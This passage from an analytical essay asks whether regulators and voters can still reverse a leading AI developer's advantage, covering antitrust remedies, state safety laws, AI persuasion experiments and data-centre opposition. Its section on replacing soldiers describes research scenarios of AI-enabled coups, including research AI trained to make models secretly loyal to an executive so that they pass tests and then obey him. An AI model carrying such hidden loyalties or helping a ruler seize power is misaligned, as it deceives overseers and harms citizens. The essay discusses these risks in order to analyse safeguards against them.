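Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In AI, a breakup might mean making a cloud company sell its model business, so that it would have no reason to favour its own models when chips were scarce. Such a breakup could backfire. Google backs the rent on Anthropic's data centres, and a rule that kept cloud companies out of AI development might have denied Anthropic the support that helped it overtake OpenAI.

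Merger control has to cover hire-and-license deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in 2024 that the deal was a merger under British law, but approved it. An authority has the best chance of helping if it acts before the staff move.

Public compute would help universities, start-ups and the regulators themselves, but it is expensive. Matching the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025 would cost about $72 billion before running costs, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. A government could help smaller developers sooner by renting capacity for them, though in a shortage it would bid against other challengers.

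Audits and disclosure shorten the first step, though they don't slow a leader directly. If developers had to report the capability of their best internal model each month, officials could see a research lead growing before a developer released anything. Officials could share the figures among themselves without publishing details that would help rivals copy the model.

### What regulators can do now

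American states have begun to require some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

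These are safety laws, so they don't give the states power to reduce a company's lead. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws could still help a competition authority notice a problem, especially if an employee reports one.

The European Union can act without first proving that a company abused a monopoly. Under its Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must follow a list of rules, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The act already requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings, with a six-month timetable, to specify how Google must do this and whether AI chatbots qualify to receive the data. In November 2025, it had begun investigating whether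 the act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The act does not list AI models as a separate category, but another law, the AI Act, lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale if they are dangerous.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also has a deadline. It normally has nine months to decide whether a company has "strategic market status", a designation that lets the authority write rules for that company. It gave Google this status in search in October 2025, after an investigation that began in January. The decision covered AI-written answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant. The authority must then consult on each rule before imposing it, so work on remedies only starts after the nine months. Even so, the American court took five times as long to reach a comparable point.

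### A test for whether it is too late

To judge whether regulators can still reverse a lead, an analyst can estimate two periods for each remedy that could weaken the relevant loop. The first is the time until the remedy takes effect, including appeals and the time rivals need to use it. The second is the time until the remedy would no longer work. If the first period is longer than the second for every such remedy, regulators cannot reverse the lead.

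The first estimate often leaves out the delays that follow the order. The Department of Justice notes that Mehta expected it would take years for data sharing to affect competition significantly. Google also has up to six months to build the system for sharing user data after officials settle the privacy rules.

A remedy can stop working if the shared data goes out of date or the leader no longer needs the loop that the remedy targets. It can also fail if the rivals it was meant to help have closed or sold themselves to the leader, or if the lead has grown too large for the remedy to reverse.

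The earlier carry-over model illustrates the last of these. Suppose a lead is 2.0, its carry-over is 1.1, and unequal inputs add 0.5 a year. The lead grows to 2.7 after one year, 3.5 after two, 4.3 after three and 5.2 after four. A regulator plans to give rivals enough data and compute to change the yearly push from 0.5 to −0.5. As before, this shrinks the lead only if it is below 5.0. The remedy will therefore work if it takes two years, but fail if it takes as long as the Google case.

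The answer depends heavily on the carry-over. If the carry-over were 1.0 instead of 1.1, the same remedy would reduce the lead by 0.5 a year no matter when it started. Since nobody can measure carry-over that precisely, an analyst should try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes.

A lead may disappear without regulators' intervention, as OpenAI's did, so uncertainty is not always a reason to act at once. Early on, it makes more sense for regulators to take steps that are easy to undo, such as collecting information, blocking exclusive contracts for a limited time, and preparing a detailed remedy before they need it. If they wait to start until they have proof that a lead is compounding, the proof may come too late to use.

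All these remedies assume that the regulator is independent of the operator. When the operator is the government, officials who try to restrain it can lose their jobs, which leaves only courts, legislators and voters to restrain it.

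## Can voters still reverse the lead?

Voters can replace a government that refuses to restrain an operator or is itself the operator. For this to change the operator's conduct, voters need accurate information about that conduct, and the government they elect needs the power to act. Officials, police and soldiers then have to carry out the new government's orders. Rulers must also depend on the public's work and taxes, because otherwise they lose little by ignoring the vote.

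The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish power that people hold by law, such as the right to vote, from power that they hold in fact, through money, weapons or the ability to organise. The distinction helps explain why rulers who feared revolution gave poor people the vote. People who threaten a revolt have power in fact only while they stay organised, so they have little reason to trust a promise of better treatment later. A right to vote lasts longer, but it still depends on people who can defend it by striking, protesting or refusing illegal orders. If obedient AI made those people unnecessary, citizens could still have the right to vote but no means to enforce it.

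### Replacing the people who could refuse

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had even an attempt. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought say this is because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A general who plans a coup has to persuade some of them to join and the rest to stay out of the way. If AI-controlled robots replaced the soldiers, whoever the robots obeyed would not have to persuade anyone.

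This can happen without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots because tension with a rival country is rising. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order. A company executive could instead tell an obedient research AI to make the models it trains secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would behave normally in tests, then obey the executive once an army relied on them.

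A president could also take control through elections. In a scenario Forethought describes, a head of state uses exclusive access to the best AI to win landslide majorities, take selected opponents to court and justify emergency powers, and then dissolves the legislature. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits checked for violations. Once the president was secure in power, a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

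These scenarios require AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and most of the military ones also require armies to deploy it widely. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law, and divide control of it so that no one person commands enough to stage a coup. A ruler might try to remove these safeguards, but Forethought argues that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. That protection may be weak. The US government ordered Anthropic's models off the market, and a government with that power could threaten a supplier that refused to change its terms.

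### The intelligence curse

A government could also stop depending on its citizens without a coup. Some countries that live on oil or minerals do worse for their people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A ruler who gets money from oil wells has less reason to build schools, or to offer political rights in return for taxes. Some writers predict an "intelligence curse", in which states and companies that earn their money from AI lose the same reasons to invest in people.

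Automation could give a government more reason to listen to an AI company than to the country's workers, as an invented example shows. Suppose taxes on wages provide $80 of every $100 the government collects, and taxes on AI companies provide $5. If a tenth of workers strike, the government loses $8. After automation, wages provide $10 and AI companies $80, so the same strike costs the government $1. But if one AI company pays half of the industry's taxes, its threat to move abroad puts $40 at risk.

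*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar change in tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI to predict and stop protests needs those workers and soldiers less. Laws could also become harder for citizens to understand or challenge if AI drafts and interprets them. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

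In this account, nobody has to seize power, and each step can look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans in general will lose influence to AI systems, but their argument about states also applies if every system obeys, because rulers would still need fewer citizens.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

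The evidence on oil is mixed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political effects may appear only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenue helped them industrialise, and oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. A country with strong institutions might manage its AI income equally well.

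However, the comparison with Norway understates the danger in one respect. Oil can replace citizens' taxes, but Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers. Advanced AI could replace both their taxes and their labour.

AI also differs from oil in who owns it. In many oil states the government owns the oil, but private companies own most frontier AI. To get revenue from AI, a government would have to tax those companies, and their owners might resist. Private ownership could protect citizens from a ruler, because the ruler wouldn't control all the wealth. It could also leave both the ruler and the citizens dependent on the same few companies.

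The intelligence curse also gives too little weight to votes. Pensioners seldom strike or serve in the army, and many pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This shows that the legal right to vote can protect people who have little economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to retire one day and would object if a government stopped counting old people's votes. Nobody knows how well the right to vote would protect a whole population that had lost its economic leverage.

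### Can AI persuade voters?

An operator might not need to ignore an election if its AI could change how people vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested AI against human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change relative to that group.

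| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How many more points AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points. The human debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

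AI had an advantage because it could write more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of AI's persuasive effect remained after one month.

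At a generous estimate, a 13-point shift in agreement with a policy would change the votes of 13 in every 100 people who talked to a campaign's AI. If the AI talked to 10% of voters just before an election, it would move 1.3% of all votes and change the winner's margin by 2.6 points. If it talked to them several months earlier, it would change the margin by about 0.4 points. Either effect could decide a close race but would not produce a landslide.

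Reaching voters may be harder than persuading them. The study's participants were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much time. A company whose assistant people already consult every day has a large advantage, since it can return to a subject before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. Even if every campaign had equal access to the same model, the model's operator could favour one side.

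### Can citizens use AI too?

Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might support more direct democracy by making it easier to combine many people's preferences, and might make government more transparent. A residents' group could have AI read a long planning application overnight and find the clause about water use. A journalist could use it to check every contract a ministry signed against the donations its minister received.

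These uses help voters get the information they need, but don't ensure that anyone acts on it. Evidence of corruption is useful if a prosecutor will bring a case and police will carry out the court's order. If the ruler's own AI does both jobs, citizens could know what is wrong and still be unable to stop it. The Chinese evidence suggests that citizens also find it harder to organise where the police use AI against protest.

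### The vote against data centres

American voters have shown that they can still obstruct some of the richest companies in the world. Local opposition led to the cancellation of six data centre projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026), about two and a half times OpenAI's capacity that year.

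Other counts are higher because they include delays. Stan (2026) reports in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that 833 local groups blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. The number fell to 45 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A delayed project may still go ahead, so cancellations are better evidence of voters' power. In the third quarter, opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

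On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists seventeen full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the results. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. Most of the rest refused to rezone land or added conditions, such as a public vote on large projects.

In the same elections, Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which Republicans had run for decades, after electricity bills became a major issue. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in data centre construction. Ruddock notes that statewide races rarely depend on one issue, but finds that the AI industry's election spending achieved little.

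Opposition to data centres extends well beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But Trapnell lists concerns about water, electricity, land and noise. Voters who object to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about whether OpenAI or Anthropic is too far ahead.

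Blocking data centres might protect a leader. Suppose the leader has 10 gigawatts of compute, its rival has 5, and each plans to add another 10. If both succeed, the leader goes from having twice as much compute as its rival to having 1.33 times as much. If voters stop all construction, the leader still has twice as much. Local bans also leave companies free to build elsewhere. A limit would reduce a lead only if it restricted the leader more than its rivals, for example by capping the share of a region's electricity that one company could reserve.

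Winning a vote may not stop a project, either. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. Local governments elsewhere have more control. In OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), a land-use expert says they are "really the only ones who can turn down a data center project". Voters' power therefore depends on whether the office they control has the authority to refuse a project.

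### Bills to stop the most powerful AI

National politicians have proposed much broader limits. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

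*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, so it would cover an obedient system that its operator could use for a coup. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations.

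If a permanent ban stopped developers at a fixed level of capability, a rival four months behind would catch up in capability four months after the leader reached that level. A pause that stopped everyone at once would preserve the gap. Neither would take away the leader's money, customers or chips. The new agency would be part of the president's cabinet, so it would be a poor check on a president who wanted such a system for personal use.

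Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much smaller measures. The proposals show that politicians now think limits on AI can win support. But apart from the state safety laws already in force, the limits American voters have obtained are mostly local and concern land use.

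### A test for whether voters can still act

Suppose the opposition wins the next election on a promise to restrain a particular operator. If the operator still wouldn't have to change its conduct, voters can't reverse the lead.

| Condition | Voters can probably still act if | It may be too late if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People can compare news and AI assistants from independent sources | One operator supplies most of them, and outsiders can't check for bias |
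| Power to act | The new government can restrain the operator under existing law | It needs a new law or treaty that the operator can delay |
| Officials | Control of police and military AI passes to the new government with the office | The outgoing leader or a supplier keeps control |
| Dependence | The state could manage without the operator's taxes and services | Losing them would stop hospitals, the army or other essential services |

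The answer also depends on speed. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress could make elections too slow to matter. Suppose an operator's advantage doubles every six months, the next election is a year away, and the winners take office two months later. If they can act immediately under existing law, the advantage will by then be about five times as large as it is now. If they first need another year to pass a new law, it will be about 20 times as large.

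By this test, American voters could still restrain an AI developer in December 2026. The order against Anthropic showed that the government can act without a new law, and the government still depends on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Voters would find it harder to restrain the operator if that were the president, who would hold those same government powers. They would then need courts, Congress, state governments and members of the armed forces to refuse illegal orders.

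A government can test how much it depends on an AI company before it has to confront that company. It could run a tax office, a hospital and a military headquarters for a week without their main AI supplier and record what stops working. If officials are too afraid of the disruption to run the test, the supplier already has considerable leverage over the government, whoever wins the election.
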